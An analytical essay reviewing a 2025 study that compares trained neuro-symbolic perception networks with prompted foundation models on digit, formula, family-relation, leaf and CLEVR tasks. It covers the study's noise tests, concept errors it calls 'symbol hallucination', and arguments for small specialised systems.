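In *The Road to Generalizable Neuro-Symbolic Learning Should be Paved with Foundation Models*, Stein, Velingker and colleagues (2025) tested whether a foundation model can replace the trained perception module. They asked the model to name the concepts in an input and passed its answers to a symbolic program. For comparison, they used Scallop and ISED to train networks from final answers. The five tasks were adding five handwritten digits, evaluating handwritten formulas, working out family relations from text, identifying plants from pictures of leaves, and answering questions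 about CLEVR scenes.

| Task | Best trained system | Best prompted model | Trained minus prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five digits | 97.5% (Scallop) | 86.0% (GPT-4o) | +11.5 |
| Formulas | 96.6% (Scallop) | 71.0% (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | +25.6 |
| Family relations | 40.0% (Scallop) | 79.0% (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | −39.0 |
| Leaves | 82.3% (ISED) | 50.9% (GPT-4o) | +31.4 |
| CLEVR questions | 75.0% (Scallop) | 90.0% (Qwen2.5-VL-72B) | −15.0 |

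The trained systems did better on three tasks and the prompted models on two. Prompting did best on ordinary language and simple scenes, which are probably common in a foundation model's training data. It did worst on leaves, where the program needs technical distinctions such as whether an edge is smooth or finely serrated.

Stein and colleagues argue that the gap shrinks as the models grow, so training specialised networks has diminishing returns. Most of their results fit this. On CLEVR, Qwen scored 25% with 3 billion parameters, 65% with 7 billion and 90% with 72 billion. But on formulas, InternVL scored 14% with 38 billion parameters and 0% with 78 billion, and on leaves, the larger of two Llama models did worse than the smaller one.

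All of these models are also well behind those of late 2026, so prompting can probably achieve more now than the table shows. Better models could close the gap on digits and formulas without any change to the method. The gap on leaves may be harder to close, because some of the distinctions the program needs are difficult to see in the pictures.

Changing the source of the perception module also changes several other things in the experiment. The prompted models are much larger than the trained networks and have learned from far more data. Each prompt also contained two to nine worked examples with the correct concept, while the trained networks had labels only for the answers. The coin experiment by Manhaeve and colleagues showed that even ten concept labels can make a large difference to a system trained from final answers.

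Another of their experiments comes closer to isolating the program's effect. It tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on family relations and CLEVR questions, either with the program or with instructions to reason step by step in words. As the questions became more complex, accuracy with the program stayed higher and more stable. But the program also divided the task into smaller questions. For family relations, it needed only the relation between two people at a time. Some of the benefit may come from this division. A useful control would be a model that answers the same small questions and then combines the answers in words.

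### What the noise test measures

Stein and colleagues also added 3% random noise to the images. The trained system lost 21 points on formulas and 11 on leaves, while the prompted system lost 6 on each. They conclude that training on a specialised dataset makes a network more likely to overfit to that dataset's peculiarities.

The trained systems were less robust but probably still more accurate. Subtracting the losses from the best scores in the table gives about 76% (trained) and 65% (prompted) on formulas, and 71% and 45% on leaves. An earlier version of the work, by Stein, Naik and colleagues (2025) in *Neuro-Symbolic Programming in the Age of Foundation Models*, varied the noise on sums of five digits. The trained system was ahead at low noise levels but fell behind the prompted models as the noise increased.

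The obvious control is to train the small network on noisy digits as well. Adding noise to training images is easy, and the foundation models were presumably trained on many blurred and grainy pictures. Without this control, the test mostly compares a network trained only on clean images with models trained on all kinds. The program is the same in both systems, so it can't explain the difference.

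### Right answers from wrong concepts

Higher accuracy is less valuable if it comes from wrong concepts. Stein and colleagues therefore checked how often the trained system had identified the correct concepts on questions that it answered correctly and the prompted system got wrong. The share was 0.00 for family relations, 0.16 for leaves and 0.14 for CLEVR, so the extra correct answers on these three tasks rarely rested on correct concepts.

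One example shows how this happens. In a short story, Benjamin is the uncle of Timothy, Timothy is the father of William, and William is the father of Connie. The task is to work out how Benjamin is related to Connie, and the dataset lists "uncle" as the correct answer. The prompted model extracted all the relations correctly, but the program had no rule for such a distant relative and returned "unknown". Scallop's network misidentified Benjamin as Timothy's son, which would make him William's brother and therefore Connie's uncle, so the program returned "uncle".

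Here the program and the label are faulty, as well as the network. Under these rules, a system that understood the story perfectly would be marked wrong. Stein and colleagues call this *symbol hallucination*. The term is broader than "reasoning shortcut" because it includes cases where a faulty program can reach the labelled answer only from wrong concepts.

The three figures cover only questions that the prompted model got wrong, so they don't mean that the trained networks misread 84% to 100% of all inputs. If the prompted model usually names the concepts correctly, many of its errors will come from faulty rules or ambiguous images, where a correct reading is least likely to give the expected answer. For family relations, the figures also concern a system that was 39 points behind overall.

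The result for leaves depends on human judgement, because the dataset has no labels for the concepts. Ten people each answered 45 questions about whether Scallop's network had described a leaf correctly. They rejected 59% of its descriptions of edges, 60% of shapes and 47% of textures. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.32 for edges, 0.34 for shapes and 0.05 for textures, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People could therefore hardly judge the network's descriptions of texture. The network might have learned to detect a real feature that they couldn't see, or it might only have learned which description leads to the right species.

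The measure may be too strict for CLEVR. In one example, the trained network got the size of a sphere wrong, but the question didn't depend on that sphere. The same mistake could matter for another question.

These doubts make the exact numbers less certain, but the basic finding still makes it hard to credit the rules for a gain. A trained system can beat a prompted one because its network has adapted to flaws in the program. In that case, the higher score is not evidence that the program contains useful knowledge, and correcting the program could make the system worse until it is retrained.

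### The case for small systems

Marra and colleagues do not mention this study, but they defend the kind of system it criticises. They think researchers should reconsider using foundation models for tasks that simpler tools can handle, and should judge systems by financial cost, energy use and computing needs as well as accuracy.

In digit recognition, for example, the LeNet5 network that Skryagin and colleagues trained in SLASH has about 44,000 parameters and classifies 98.8% of MNIST digits correctly. Qwen2.5-VL-72B has 72 billion parameters, more than a million times as many. It gets 79% of sums of five digits right, which implies that it reads roughly 95% of single digits correctly, and it has to process each of the five images separately. The small network would be the obvious choice for a company that reads millions of forms, as long as the forms look like the network's training data.

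The other part of the argument is that a symbolic layer can guarantee that an output or action meets a formal specification, and that a person can trace which concepts led to it. A prompted model that feeds a program has these advantages too. For example, Stein and colleagues could trace an error on a CLEVR scene to Gemini mistaking a green cylinder's material for rubber. In both designs, the explanation covers the program's reasoning but not how the network arrived at its concepts. Marra and colleagues also stress that a guarantee means little if the concepts don't have their intended meanings, and the trained systems did badly on this.

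Despite this contrast, both groups want to keep an explicit program and consider it reasonable to *distil* a foundation model, which means training a small model to imitate it. Stein and colleagues also accept that specialised fields may require further training because foundation models were trained on too little of their data. They regard choosing the concepts and writing the program as the main remaining problem. In one of their examples, ChatGPT wrote incorrect code to answer a CLEVR question.

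Another useful experiment would use distillation. One small network would learn the concepts from a foundation model's labels, and another of the same size would learn them from final answers. Both would use the same program, so the two systems would differ only in where their knowledge of the concepts came from. Running each with and without the program would show how much the rules still add.
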